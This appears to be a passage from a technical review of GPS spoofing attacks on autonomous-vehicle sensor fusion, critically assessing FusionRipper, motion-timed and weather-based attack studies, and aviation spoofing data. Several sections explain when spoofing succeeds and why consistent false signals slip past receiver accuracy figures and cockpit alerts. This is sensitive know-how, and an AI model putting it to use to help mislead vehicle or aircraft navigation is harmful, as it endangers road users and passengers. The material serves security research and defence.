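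### Settings chosen in hindsight

The success rates of 91% and above depend on the attacker using the best settings for each drive. Shen and colleagues tried 180 combinations of settings on every drive and reported the most successful one. The best combination was different for each of the six drives, and a real attacker would not know it in advance.

The researchers therefore also tested attack settings chosen beforehand. They selected a combination of settings using four of the KAIST drives, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each drive had been the test drive once. The average success rate was 84.2% for leaving the road and 80.7% for entering the opposite lane. With the best settings chosen in hindsight, the same five drives averaged 98.7% and 95.7%, about 15 percentage points higher for each goal.

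The lower figures better estimate what an attacker could achieve, but they are still somewhat favourable to the attack. Shen and colleagues had tuned the selection procedure itself on the same five drives. KAIST had recorded all five with the same vehicle, and the procedure relies on an attacker being able to practise on cars of the target's model. Shen leaves these conditions out when he says in UC Irvine (2020), the university's account of the research, that attackers who follow a self-driving car for two minutes "will almost always (97% chance)" find an opportunity. That chance applies only to an attacker who already has the right settings.

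The results also depend on how precisely the attacker can place the false position. Shen and colleagues added random errors to the false positions, with a standard deviation of about 6 cm, to represent mistakes in tracking the target and in the receiver's response. On the Apollo drive, this lowered the success rates by less than one percentage point. With errors three times as large, the rates fell to 84.3% and 74.2%. Zhang and colleagues later ran FusionRipper with tripled errors as a baseline for their own attack on Apollo's filter, and it succeeded 59.5% and 45.5% of the time. They used a recording they call Baidu-64 and do not explain why their figures are so much lower than the original ones. An attack that works about half the time is still a serious danger, but the gap between the two studies is much wider than any difference between the confident drives.

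### From false positions in software to a crash

In all of these tests, Shen and colleagues replaced the GPS positions in recorded data with false ones and did not broadcast a satellite signal. On the road, an attacker would first have to take over the GPS receiver and keep control of it while both vehicles moved. Shen and colleagues cite earlier demonstrations of GPS spoofing on cars and other targets as evidence that this step is practical, and say they did not attempt it themselves because of cost and legal restrictions.

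Another limitation of recorded data is that the car has already driven its route, so it cannot respond to the attack. In the main tests, Shen and colleagues assumed that an error in the estimate would move the car equally far in the opposite direction. They checked this on the Apollo drive by running Apollo's control software, calculating how its steering would have moved the car, and changing the LiDAR and inertial data to match. The success rates were 97.0% for leaving the road and 93.9% for entering the opposite lane, close to the original 98.0% and 97.0%. The assumption seems sound for that drive, although the calculation left out details such as tyre friction and changes in the raw laser scans.

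For a complete test, Shen, Won and colleagues connected Apollo's full driving software to LGSVL, a simulator that generates new sensor data as the car moves. *Demo* (2021) describes two scenarios. In one, the car drifts left into a concrete barrier between the two directions of traffic. In the other, it drifts right, crosses the kerb and hits a stop sign. A software component replaced the simulated GPS positions with false ones, so this test did not include a radio signal either.

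The simulated crashes show that a take-over can get through Apollo's perception, planning and control software and cause a collision, but they are weak evidence about ordinary driving. According to *FusionRipper*, the research group's project page, the car was travelling at 1 m/s, slower than walking pace, and the group had switched off the planner's response to traffic lights and stop signs so that the car would drive longer without stopping. Two demonstrations also don't establish a success rate. Zhang and colleagues have since made a real vehicle strike a kerb, but they too injected the false positions in software.

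### Two research filters

Shen and colleagues could obtain only one production-grade filter, Apollo's. To see whether the attack would work on others, they added two filters designed for general robotics. One, which they call JS-MSF, is their own implementation of a published design by Joan Solà. The other, ETH-MSF, is open-source software that researchers at ETH Zürich developed for drones. They ran all three filters on the Apollo drive and allowed two minutes for each attack.

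| Filter | Error without an attack | FusionRipper: off the road / opposite lane | Random false positions: off the road / opposite lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.054 m | 98.0% / 97.0% | 3.7% / 0.2% |
| JS-MSF | 1.91 m | 100% / 100% | 97.4% / 92.4% |
| ETH-MSF | 1.17 m | 100% / 100% | 95.9% / 72.5% |

(Apollo's error is the figure that Baidu reported from its own road tests. The errors of the other two are from the Apollo drive.)

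The perfect scores add little evidence that the weakness is general. Even without an attack, both research filters had errors larger than the 0.895 m that takes a car off a local road, so neither could have kept a car in its lane. Random false positions were almost as effective against them as FusionRipper, so the results cannot show that the attack's careful timing works on other designs. Shen and colleagues themselves call the two filters very unstable. To reach 100% for the opposite lane on ETH-MSF, they also had to use settings outside their usual range.

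Random false positions pushed Apollo off the road only 3.7% of the time, so a well-tuned filter does resist crude spoofing. Shen and colleagues did not report $P$ for the research filters, so we can't attribute Apollo's advantage over them to lower uncertainty. They suggest that the advantage comes from extra design features and better tuning, which would improve Apollo's accuracy as well as its confidence.

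The case that other vehicles share the weakness therefore rests on the equations, which apply to any Kalman filter that combines GPS and LiDAR with a gate. Shen and colleagues say they do not know whether other companies' vehicles are vulnerable. On their project page, they exclude Tesla's Autopilot because it follows the lane with cameras and does not depend on this kind of fusion. They contacted 29 companies developing or testing highly automated cars. UC Irvine reported that by August 2020, 17 had replied that they were investigating, one of those was working on a fix, and a few companies already had some protection against GPS spoofing. In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023), which proposes camera-based lane detection as a defence, the group still knew of no other attack that had defeated fusion-based localization in highly automated driving.

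## Vehicle motion, surroundings and timing as sources of vulnerability

Shen and colleagues statistically analysed only one drive and found almost no association between inertial data and the take-over effect. Zhang and colleagues disputed that finding in 2025, arguing that a vehicle is easier to mislead when it accelerates or travels fast, even if its sensors are free of noise. If they are right, a filter with a low average $P$ could still be vulnerable every time the car pulls away from a traffic light, and anyone watching the car could identify those moments.

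Their first evidence came from recorded turns in which the car also changed speed. When they started FusionRipper's second stage based on the car's speed instead of its drift, the attack caused a take-over 16.7% of the time. They give no comparable rate for steady driving, so this result shows only that take-overs can happen in such turns. To isolate the effect of motion, they built a simulated filter modelled on Apollo's and fed it noise-free data.

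### How motion enters the equations

Acceleration affects the filter through the matrix $\mathbf{F}$, which advances the estimate in time. If the estimated heading is wrong by 1° while the car accelerates at 2 m/s², the inertial software assigns about 0.035 m/s² of that acceleration to the sideways direction. If nothing corrects this error, the estimated position is about 44 cm off to one side after five seconds. At constant speed on a straight road, there is no forward acceleration to misassign. The filter accounts for this effect, so heading uncertainty adds more to its uncertainty in sideways position when the car accelerates.

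The faster a car goes, the harder it is to tell from GPS velocity whether the car is drifting sideways or its heading estimate is wrong. Zhang and colleagues note on their project page that Apollo's filter and their simulated one use GPS velocity as well as GPS position. The simulated filter compares this velocity with its own estimate in the car's forward and sideways directions, so the measurement matrix $\mathbf{H}$ contains the car's speed. A heading error of 1° looks like a sideways speed of about 2 cm/s when the car travels at 1 m/s, and about 26 cm/s at 15 m/s.

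### Observability and condition number

A quantity is observable if measurements over some period are enough to determine it. For example, a parked car's accelerometers give the same reading whether the car is slightly tilted or a sensor has a small offset, so the filter cannot separate tilt from offset until the car moves.

Observability is also a matter of degree. Zhang and colleagues combined the measurement and motion matrices from each 20-second simulation into one large matrix and calculated its singular values. A large singular value means that the measurements respond strongly to some combination of the 15 estimated quantities, and a small one means that they barely respond. The condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest:

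$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

The condition number is an upper limit on how much a small relative error in the measurements can grow in the resulting estimates. With a condition number of 900, the relative error in the estimates could be up to 900 times as large as the one in the measurements.

The researchers also fed the filter false GPS positions with a constant sideways offset, and compared the resulting error with the one they expected.

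| Simulated motion | Effect on the filter | Error compared with expected |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, constant speed | Condition number rises to nearly 900 at 15 m/s; position becomes less observable | From 26% below at a standstill to 15% above at 15 m/s |
| Straight, accelerating | GPS gain rises and position becomes less observable | Up to 16% above at 2 m/s² |
| Turning at a constant 2 m/s | Condition number falls from about 60 to 40 as the turn sharpens | Changes by less than 2% on average |
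| Turning at different speeds | GPS gain first falls, then rises with speed | Up to 31% above |

The condition number is the most striking of these results but the weakest evidence about spoofing. It covers all 15 quantities together, so it can't be used to tell whether position is the one at risk. It also depends on the units, so measuring speed in kilometres per hour would change it. The loss of observability is relative too, since GPS and LiDAR measure position directly at any speed. The gain and the errors are more directly relevant to what an attacker could do.

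Even the errors come from an artificial test, in which the researchers set the filter's assumed noise so low that it reported a sideways standard deviation of about a thousandth of a millimetre. A chi-squared gate would have rejected the false positions immediately, so the test measures only how the filter responds to false positions that it accepts. Once the filter accepts them, its position estimate moves a long way despite its tiny $P$, because the assumed GPS noise is just as small.

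### How much difference motion makes

At 15 m/s, the same false positions caused an error about 55% larger than at a standstill. That increase would not defeat a filter that was otherwise resisting spoofing well. The car in the synthetic test by Shen and colleagues was travelling at 20 m/s, yet the error never exceeded 0.076 m, so high speed alone is not enough for spoofing to succeed. Speed could still matter when the filter is already close to rejecting LiDAR, because a slightly larger shift could push the next LiDAR position outside the gate.

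Zhang and colleagues checked the trend on Apollo's own filter, using data from a vehicle driven along the same straight path at five speeds from 0.5 to 4.5 m/s. The error did increase with speed, and their simulation predicted it to within 1.33% on average. But all the average errors were between 4.6 and 5.2 m, so speed changed them by 13% at most. Even at 0.5 m/s, the filter's position estimate was far outside the vehicle's lane.

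Speed probably matters because genuine GPS velocity limits the error when the car is slow, and this protection fades as the car speeds up. When the researchers removed GPS velocity from their filter in another simulation, the error was 16.68% above the expected value at every acceleration. With GPS velocity included, the error had levelled off at almost the same figure, 16.65%, at high constant speeds. $\mathbf{F}$, which the researchers present as the reason motion matters, had little effect by itself, since the error without GPS velocity stayed the same even though acceleration still changed $\mathbf{F}$.

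The protection at low speed might not exist on the road. The published attack formulas change only the GPS position, but a spoofed receiver would normally also calculate its velocity from the false signals.

If the explanation is right, motion should make little difference to the open-source Shenlan filter, which does not use GPS velocity. The attacks on it succeeded every time, both during acceleration and at constant speed. But the researchers had first searched for the starting point where each attack worked best, and they gave the false positions an unusually low variance, which raises the gain. Either choice could explain the perfect success rate without any contribution from motion.

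### Timing an attack by the car's motion

Zhang and colleagues compared their own attack with FusionRipper on the Baidu-64 recording. They started their attack at random points while the car was accelerating or cruising, and FusionRipper at random points anywhere on the route. For both attacks, they tripled the errors in the false positions and their variances, as well as the allowance for the attacker's reaction time, which averages 1.1 seconds.

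| Result | Attack timed by motion | FusionRipper |
|---|---|---|
| Car leaves the road | 82.0% | 59.5% |
| Car enters the opposite lane | 73.5% | 45.5% |
| Average time to leave the road | 16.6 s | 20.2 s |
| Average time to enter the opposite lane | 21.8 s | 24.5 s |

The new attack's duration was also more predictable. It never took more than 32 seconds, whereas FusionRipper sometimes took nearly 80 seconds because it had to wait for the car to respond to the false positions.

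These gaps are too large to be chance variation between repeated runs. In a separate test with the same tripled errors, the new attack succeeded 78.3% and 76.8% of the time, within about four percentage points of the figures above. But the repeated runs all used the same three stretches of acceleration and three of cruising, so something else about those places could have contributed to the gaps.

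The attacks being compared also differed in their settings, not just their timing, and settings alone can determine whether an attack succeeds. The researchers' motion-timed attack succeeded every time with their own settings and never with FusionRipper's. To measure the benefit of timing, they would have had to run their own settings at random moments too.

The researchers then tested a real vehicle running Apollo's driving software on a closed road, at speeds from 1 to 4 m/s. It struck the kerb during attacks on a straight and in a turn. They injected the false positions in software because the law did not allow them to broadcast false signals. They do not report how often the attack failed. The vehicle could not exceed 4.5 m/s (16 km/h), so the evidence about fast driving comes only from simulation. Although the paper lists high-speed cruising as a vulnerable state, Zhang and colleagues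 write on their project page that they excluded higher speeds because spoofing is difficult at those speeds in practice.

### Whether motion works through momentary uncertainty

These results look like a challenge to the view that low uncertainty protects a vehicle. But the filter calculates its gain from $P$, and the two have a simple relationship. The gain for a position reading equals the variance after the update divided by the variance of the reading:

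$$K = \frac{\hat{P}}{R}$$

In the earlier example, 0.008 / 0.04 = 0.2. The same relation holds for sideways position in the 15-number filter. Zhang and colleagues kept $R$ constant in their simulations, so when acceleration raised the GPS gain, the filter's reported sideways variance must have risen in the same proportion. Their appendix shows this variance also rising with speed, both before and after each update.

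The gain result therefore refines the confidence account. While the car accelerates, the filter's confidence falls and it gives GPS more weight. A designer would see this by tracking $P$ from moment to moment instead of its average.

Motion could also affect vulnerability without changing $P$. After a false reading has corrupted the estimated heading or velocity, $\mathbf{F}$ carries that error into the position by an amount that depends on the motion. The covariances in $\mathbf{P}$ also affect how far a false position moves the velocity estimate, and an alarm like Autoware's does not monitor these covariances.

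To separate these possibilities, researchers could start the same filter from the same complete $\mathbf{P}$, keep $\mathbf{P}$ and $R$ matched at every reading, apply the same false positions during different motions, and compare the errors. If the errors were equal, motion would matter only through $\mathbf{P}$. If they differed, a vehicle could be more vulnerable during some motions than others despite the same reported uncertainty.

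Shen and colleagues came close to matching $P$ across motions in one of their synthetic tests. They changed the acceleration only after fixing the conditions that determined the starting $P$, and stronger acceleration generally produced a larger error. But $P$ could still change before the second false reading, and they attribute the larger error mainly to a higher gain at that reading. Zhang and colleagues had full control of their filter but did not match $P$ across motions.

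The two groups' findings are compatible if motion affects vulnerability mainly by changing $P$. On the Apollo drive, ordinary changes in sensor quality may have altered $P$ much more than the car's motion did. A linear correlation would also miss a relationship like the one in the simulated turns, where the gain fell and then rose as speed increased.

### Predicting sensor uncertainty from outside the car

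An attacker can see a car's motion but not its $P$ or $R$. In the doctoral thesis *Spoofing Attack Technology of Autonomous Vehicle Multi-Sensor Navigation System*, Chang (2025) asked whether an attacker could estimate the uncertainty of a car's sensors from its surroundings. Tall buildings should raise GNSS uncertainty, and rain, fog and snow should raise LiDAR uncertainty because they scatter laser light. Chang left out the inertial sensors because their accuracy does not depend on the surroundings.

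High LiDAR uncertainty helps the attacker and high GNSS uncertainty hinders them, so Chang classified a setting as easy to attack if its estimated LiDAR uncertainty was high or its estimated GNSS uncertainty was low.

This makes $P$ an unreliable measure of resistance to spoofing. Suppose the example filter has a standard deviation of 10 cm before a GPS reading, and the car moves from a built-up street to an open one, where the standard deviation of the GPS reading falls from 20 cm to 10 cm. The filter's standard deviation after the reading falls from 8.9 cm to 7.1 cm, but the gain rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and the largest shift that one false reading can cause rises from 8.8 cm to 13.9 cm. The filter's uncertainty falls because it treats GPS, the sensor under attack, as more precise, and for the same reason it gives a false reading more weight.

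Chang tested the effect of buildings using drives recorded in two districts of Hong Kong. The number of satellites a car could receive, estimated from three-dimensional building models, had a correlation of about −0.5 with the uncertainty of the GNSS position. A statistical model that also used the car's speed and the visible share of the sky predicted the uncertainty with a typical error of just under 30 cm.

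Chang then simulated ten-second attacks, counting one as successful if the position error exceeded 2.86 m and the filter's defences did not detect the false positions. Of 50 attacks in places the model classified as easy, 36 succeeded (72%), compared with 8 of 50 (16%) at random places. With simpler statistical models, 28 to 32 attacks succeeded, so most of the advantage came from knowing where the buildings were rather than from the choice of model. The easy places were a few open stretches on two routes, so the 50 attacks there were not independent tests. Chang also notes that a car surrounded by dense buildings throughout its trip might never enter an easy place.

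For the weather tests, Chang took LiDAR scans from a clear-weather drive in a Hong Kong suburb and added simulated rain, fog or snow. In clear weather, 1 of 35 attacks (3%) succeeded. The table arranges the other conditions by the average uncertainty of the LiDAR position.

| Simulated weather | Average LiDAR uncertainty | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Slight fog | 1.33 m | 3% |
| Moderate rain | 1.40 m | 17% |
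| Slight snow | 1.85 m | 40% |
| Heavy rain | 2.13 m | 57% |
| Moderate snow | 2.15 m | 69% |
| Violent rain | 2.42 m | 74% |
| Heavy fog | 2.54 m | 80% |
| Heavy snow | 2.79 m | 89% |
| Violent fog | 7.41 m | 100% |

The success rate rises with every increase in LiDAR uncertainty, whatever the type of weather. This is good evidence that bad weather helps the attacker by weakening the LiDAR corrections. Chang's statement that attacks succeed more than 57% of the time in easy weather is based on counting all the conditions from heavy rain downward as easy for the attacker. Slight snow counted as difficult, but 40% of attacks still succeeded in it, so the boundary between easy and difficult is not a safety limit.

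Bad weather does not necessarily raise $P$ much either. After a Kalman filter accepts a GPS reading, the filter's position variance is lower than the variance of that reading, however poor the LiDAR match. On an open road in thick fog, a filter with accurate GPS could report low uncertainty even though it has almost nothing besides GPS to correct a false position.

The exact percentages would probably not carry over to another vehicle. Even in slight fog, the average LiDAR uncertainty was more than ten times the 10 cm error that Autoware's documentation gives for LiDAR matching in places rich in structure. The results also depend on the attack, and Chang designed this one to adapt to the car's response. In violent rain, FusionRipper succeeded only 13% of the time, averaged over a range of settings. Chang also added the false offsets to recorded GNSS positions, so each false position kept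 the uncertainty of the genuine signals at that spot.

### What an attacker gains by choosing the moment

FusionRipper has to find a filter's weak periods by trial, but an attacker could predict some of them hours ahead from buildings and weather. Acceleration is predictable seconds ahead, because cars slow down and speed up again at junctions and traffic lights. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker could wait for the car to accelerate or make it do so, since other traffic can force a car to brake and then speed up.

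An attacker who can predict where spoofing will work makes fewer failed attempts, each of which might reveal the attacker. At the rates in Chang's building test, an attacker who chose places at random would succeed in about one attempt in six, compared with more than two in three for one who chose the easy places. A success rate averaged over ordinary driving therefore understates the danger from an attacker who can choose where to strike.

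An attack can remain difficult even when it is well timed. *SoK* notes that precision is still a problem for attacks on sensor fusion that use GPS alone. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, tripling the position, variance and timing errors lowered the success rate for forcing the car off the road from 96.8% to 78.3%. The car's motion can also help a defender detect spoofing. According to *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection*, a false route can look plausible at each moment but gradually become inconsistent with the motion that other onboard sensors measure.

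Designers can make the same forecasts with better information, because the car measures its own acceleration and LiDAR uncertainty directly. Chang suggests that a vehicle at risk could slow down, stop or switch to an emergency plan. It could also give GPS less weight whenever LiDAR is poor, but in fog or heavy snow a genuine GPS signal may be its best source of position.

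## Whether sensors report more uncertainty when deceived

The filter's uncertainty $P$ depends on the variance $R$ attached to each measured position, not on the positions themselves. If a deceived sensor reported a larger $R$ with its false positions, the filter would give them less weight and $P$ would rise, which could indicate an attack.

The attack studies described so far cannot show whether a deceived sensor reports more uncertainty, because the researchers inserted false positions in software and had to choose an $R$ for them. Shen and colleagues, for example, assumed that a spoofed receiver reports ordinary uncertainty.

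Even if $R$ did rise, $P$ might barely change. Suppose spoofing triples the reported standard deviation of the GPS readings, from 20 cm to 60 cm. If GPS is the example filter's only source of position, the filter's standard deviation after each reading gradually climbs from 8.9 cm to about 16 cm. If five LiDAR positions follow each GPS reading, each with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the filter's standard deviation at the end of each cycle rises only from 3.45 cm to 3.51 cm, because LiDAR supplies nearly all the information. The larger $R$ would still protect the vehicle, since it would cut the GPS gain from about 0.07 to 0.01, but a designer who wanted a warning would have to monitor $R$ rather than $P$.

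### How a receiver calculates its accuracy

Manufacturers seldom publish their exact formulas, but the usual ingredients are signal quality, satellite geometry and fit. A receiver measures its distance to each satellite, then finds the position and clock error that fit those distances best. Let $\mathbf{y}$ hold the gaps between the measured distances and the ones expected at a rough starting position, and let $\mathbf{x}$ hold the corrections to the three coordinates and the clock. The matrix $\mathbf{G}$ contains the directions to the satellites, and $\mathbf{e}$ the measurement errors:

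$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{G}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{e}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = (\mathbf{G}^{T}\mathbf{G})^{-1}\mathbf{G}^{T}\mathbf{y}$$

If every distance has a typical error $\sigma$, the covariance of the solution is

$$\sigma^2(\mathbf{G}^{T}\mathbf{G})^{-1}$$

The second factor, called the dilution of precision, depends only on satellite geometry. Satellites spread across the sky fix a position more precisely than satellites bunched together, so they give a smaller multiplier. With a $\sigma$ of 1 m and a horizontal dilution of 1.5, the receiver reports a horizontal accuracy of 1.5 m.

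To set $\sigma$, a receiver can assume larger errors for weak signals, which have a low carrier-to-noise ratio. It can also use the residuals, $\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{y} - \mathbf{G}\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, which are the disagreements left over at the best-fitting position. With $n$ satellites, the estimate is

$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{\mathbf{r}^{T}\mathbf{r}}{n-4}$$

Now suppose a spoofer imitates every satellite so that all the distances agree on a position displaced by $\mathbf{a}$. This adds $\mathbf{G}\mathbf{a}$ to $\mathbf{y}$, which moves the solution by exactly $\mathbf{a}$ and leaves the residuals unchanged. The geometry hardly changes either, because the satellites are about 20,200 km up and a displacement of a few metres barely alters their directions. The receiver therefore reports the same accuracy as before.

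Inconsistent false signals, by contrast, tend to increase the reported uncertainty. If one of eight satellites has a distance error of 10 m, the estimate of $\sigma$ typically rises from 1 m to about 3.7 m, and the reported accuracy worsens in proportion. The estimate stays at 1 m if all eight distances are consistent with a position 10 m away. A receiver that tracks a mixture of true and false signals may therefore report a larger $R$ until it tracks only false ones.

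An attacker can also influence the satellite geometry. *Cryptography Is Not Enough* (2022), a study of attacks that relay authenticated satellite signals, found that the choice of satellites affects how precisely an attacker controls the false position. Well-spread satellites give better control and also lower the dilution of precision. On a street where buildings hide much of the sky, a full set of false signals could make the receiver report better accuracy than before the attack.

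### Signal quality under spoofing

The carrier-to-noise ratio can look normal during spoofing, even though false signals have to be stronger than genuine ones, because it compares the signal with the noise around it. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing* (2024), a technical guide from a group of flight operations professionals, explains that spoofers often broadcast noise along with the false signals. The noise drowns out the true signals, and the false ones exceed it by a normal amount. The receiver therefore still calculates a sensible ratio, although the total power at its antenna is much higher than usual.

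That excess power is useful evidence. Kriezis (2025) uses the carrier-to-noise ratio together with a calibrated measure of received power to tell normal reception from jamming, spoofing and blocked signals. He checked the method in jamming tests in Norway and with receivers deployed in Poland and the southeast Mediterranean. The method does not use the receiver's position or its accuracy figure.

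Direct measurements of a receiver's estimated accuracy during spoofing are hard to find, but recordings from real incidents could supply them. Inside GNSS's *How Can Measurements of Low-Cost Receivers be Used to Detect and Analyze RF Interference?* describes a ship that encountered both jamming and spoofing on its way from the Aegean to Haifa in the summer of 2024. The ship carried two u-blox F9P receivers, which output an estimated accuracy with every position.

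One recording would not show whether sensors report more uncertainty under all attacks. According to *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices*, the effect on a receiver depends on the spoofer's sophistication, the relative power of the false and genuine signals, and the receiver's resistance. The survey also distinguishes targeted attacks, which impose a chosen false route, from broader ones that deny service or cause random errors. A broad attack has more chances to disturb the accuracy figure because it does not have to match the victim's true position at the start.

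### The uncertainty figures in a cockpit

Civil aviation has far more experience of real spoofing than the car industry. Spoofing began to affect airliners severely in September 2023. By January 2024 it affected about 300 flights a day, and OPSGROUP counted 41,000 affected flights between mid-July and mid-August 2024. The signals mostly come from military units defending against drones, and OPSGROUP found no evidence that anyone was deliberately targeting civil aircraft.

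Airliners display a figure much like a car filter's $P$. The flight management system combines satellite, inertial and radio navigation into one position, and calculates the radius of a circle that should contain the aircraft 95% of the time. Most manufacturers call this radius Estimated Position Uncertainty (EPU), and Boeing calls it Actual Navigation Performance (ANP), although it is still an estimate. Each route or approach has a limit, its Required Navigation Performance (RNP), and the crew gets an alert if the calculated radius exceeds it.

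The GPS Spoofing Workgroup's *GPS Spoofing Crew Guidance* (2024) recommends that crews monitor EPU and ANP, and warns that jamming now typically comes before spoofing. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European aviation regulator, lists EPU and positions from non-satellite navigation aids among the things to monitor where spoofing is possible.

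The advice has some support from experience. The crews of about 20 aircraft reported the first wave of spoofing over northern Iraq. OPSGROUP lists uncertainty about the navigation position among the common symptoms, along with degraded flight management systems and apparent failures of the inertial system. Some crews could no longer navigate without directions from air traffic control.

However, a rise in EPU does not necessarily mean that the receiver detected that the signals were false. According to the *GPS interference Report*, a guide for crews, the flight management system falls back on inertial or radio navigation under jamming, and EPU rises to the level of that less accurate source. The same should happen if the system compares a false GPS position with its other sources and rejects it. In both cases EPU rises because the aircraft has stopped using GPS, so it would not rise for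 this reason if the system accepted the false position.

### When a false position brings no alert

NASA's undated analysis *B777 Alerting Issues* lists the alerts and cues that Boeing 777 pilots can expect when GPS reception is poor and when someone is spoofing the signal. It shows that these alerts and cues depend heavily on whether the system accepts the false position.

| Alert or cue | Poor GPS reception | Spoofing |
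|---|---|---|
| Caution message that the aircraft cannot meet its RNP, with a beeper | When ANP exceeds RNP | Not listed |
| Amber ANP displays, if installed | When ANP exceeds RNP | Only in the subset of cases where ANP exceeds RNP |
| Message to verify the position | GPS and flight computer differ by over 12 nautical miles for 5 seconds | Same threshold |
| Any sound | Beeper | None |

Pilots get no alert or cue if none of these thresholds is reached and they do not see the map shift. The lists may not be complete, since an ANP above the limit should trigger the caution message whatever the cause. But the pattern fits the filter equations, in which poor reception raises the calculated uncertainty but a false position that looks accurate may not.

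The 12-mile threshold has the same weakness as a test on the innovation. It compares GPS with the flight computer's position, but NASA notes that the flight computer weights GPS heavily because GPS is normally so accurate. If a false GPS position moves gradually, the flight computer's position can move with it, so the difference may never reach 12 miles. Pilots may then think the inertial or radio navigation is faulty.

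Aircraft differ in how easily this happens. *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025), a leaflet from IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, warns that some systems prioritize satellite positions even when the inertial and radio positions are valid. However, *Navigating Turbulence* (Felux, Lenders and colleagues, 2025) reports that most passenger aircraft have detected spoofing effectively and excluded GPS, and that smaller and less well-equipped aircraft are at greater risk. This suggests that comparisons between sensors make the typical airliner safer than the NASA tables alone would imply.

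### The accuracy codes that aircraft broadcast

Aircraft also broadcast figures that correspond more closely to $R$. About twice a second, a system called ADS-B transmits the aircraft's position, usually straight from the GPS receiver without inertial data. It also transmits two quality codes. The Navigation Accuracy Category for Position (NACp) describes the expected accuracy. The Navigation Integrity Category (NIC) represents the radius of a circle that should contain the true position with very high probability, and a higher code means a smaller circle. Aireon, which collects these broadcasts by satellite, explains in *GPS Anomaly Trends* (2025) that NIC is a coded form of the receiver's horizontal protection limit.

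Jamming clearly lowers the codes. Felux and colleagues write that NIC typically falls from above 6 to 0, and they map jamming by counting the aircraft in an area that broadcast low values. During an interference event near Denver, aircraft that normally reported a NIC of at least 7 broadcast lower values, according to *Locating GNSS Interference Sources using ADS-B with Non-linear Least Squares*.

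To find spoofing, Felux and colleagues instead search the positions for jumps, impossible speeds and inconsistent altitudes, and keep only false locations that several aircraft share. In *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025*, Lo, Liu and colleagues (2026) also rely on large jumps. They mention changes in the accuracy and integrity codes as another possible sign, but know of no public spoofing map that uses them.

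PNT Labs' *GNSS Spoofing Detection in Aviation using ADS-B Data* (2026), a white paper from an Australian testing group, makes the strongest claim about the codes, that NIC and NACp often stay normal during spoofing because the receiver treats the false signals as genuine. The results of its three case studies are more mixed. For an event over Myanmar, the paper plots PIC, a similar code in which 11 means a radius below 0.1 nautical miles and anything under 7 suggests interference. For an event near Townsville, it describes the changes in PIC but does not plot them.

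| Event | False position | Integrity code |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, August 2024 | In line with a parallel runway | No drop like the one jamming causes |
| Myanmar, July 2025 | More than 3,000 miles away | Fell from 11 to scattered values, some below 6 and some 0 |
| Townsville, Australia, September 2024 | Two jumps, of 15 and 30 seconds | Fell shortly before the spoofing and stayed low afterwards |

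Only the Lima case clearly supports the claim, and for that case the white paper plots the aircraft's altitude and the result of an outside position check, but not the codes themselves. The check compares the broadcast position with one that Aireon calculates from the broadcast's arrival times at several satellites, and raises a flag if the two differ by more than 3 nautical miles. Its result is hard to interpret because a shift onto a parallel runway would normally be smaller than that, and PNT Labs does not explain the discrepancy. Aireon supplied the data and also sells the check.

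The other two cases fit the idea that jamming changes the code. PNT Labs describes the Myanmar event as a mixture of spoofing and jamming. At Townsville, the code fell before the position jumped. Lo and colleagues describe the same order of events near Kaliningrad, where an aircraft lost its position, jumped to a false one, lost that too and then recovered. An attacker who spoofed without jamming would remove much of this warning.

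PNT Labs says that spoofed aircraft "often" broadcast good codes, but it does not count how many do. The claim is plausible mainly because NIC depends on the protection limit, which receivers usually calculate with RAIM, and RAIM cannot detect false signals that all agree with one another.

Low reported uncertainty after an attack is also weak evidence that a receiver has recovered. Felux and colleagues examined 397 transatlantic flights that had encountered spoofing over the Black Sea, and found that 10% were still broadcasting severely reduced navigation performance when they reached the ocean. The other 90% had apparently recovered or never degraded badly. But OPSGROUP warns that a receiver can appear normal and still produce false positions hours later, because it has stored false data about the satellites' orbits, and recommends a full reset after any exposure.

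### From aircraft to cars

The reason a consistent set of false signals can score well applies to any satellite receiver, including those in cars. Autoware's optional package for filtering GPS positions by their reported standard deviation would accept positions computed from such signals. An attack that begins with jamming could also give cars the same early warning.

That warning would be harder to interpret on a city street. An airliner at cruising height has an open view of the sky, so a sudden loss of accuracy points strongly to interference. A car loses accuracy whenever it passes between tall buildings or under a bridge, so an alarm sensitive enough to catch the start of an attack would often sound on ordinary drives.

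Aviation data are too coarse to show whether a receiver's accuracy figure changes during an error of one metre. The finest integrity code in PNT Labs' table stands for a radius of 0.004 nautical miles (7.4 m), about eight times the error that takes Apollo's reference car off a local road. The data also come mostly from untargeted spoofing that moves aircraft by miles, since the search for jumps would miss smaller, smoother shifts. An attacker who follows one car and starts from its true position should cause less disturbance.

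Some car receivers might be more likely than those on airliners to report higher uncertainty when spoofed. Real-time kinematic positioning compares the satellite signals at the car with those at a reference station to within a fraction of their wavelength. If false signals do not match this closely, the receiver should lose its centimetre-level solution, and $R$ would jump. Many car receivers also use several satellite systems and frequencies, whereas airliners rely on GPS and mostly on a single civil frequency. If a spoofer imitates only some of the signals, the distances the receiver measures to the satellites will disagree. OPSGROUP expects this protection to be short-lived, because spoofers can easily add more signals. Whether either feature raises $R$ still needs to be tested by broadcasting false signals to a car receiver, inside a shielded room or with permission, and recording $R$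 throughout.

### How scan matching produces a covariance

A LiDAR locator has no satellites to check, and its $R$ has to come from the match between the laser scan and the map. Matching software adjusts the vehicle's estimated position until the distances between the scan points and the mapped surfaces are as small as possible. How sharply the fit worsens on either side of the best position indicates how well the scene fixes that position. Mathematically, this sharpness is a matrix called the Hessian:

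$$\mathbf{H} = \sum_i \mathbf{J}_i^{T}\mathbf{J}_i, \qquad \text{covariance} \approx \sigma^2\,\mathbf{H}^{-1}$$

Here $\mathbf{J}_i$ is how much the distance for point $i$ changes when the estimated position changes, and $\sigma$ is now the typical error of a single point. In a tunnel, the walls fix the sideways position well, but shifting the estimated position forward hardly changes the fit. $\mathbf{H}$ is therefore small in the forward direction, and the variance in that direction is correctly large.

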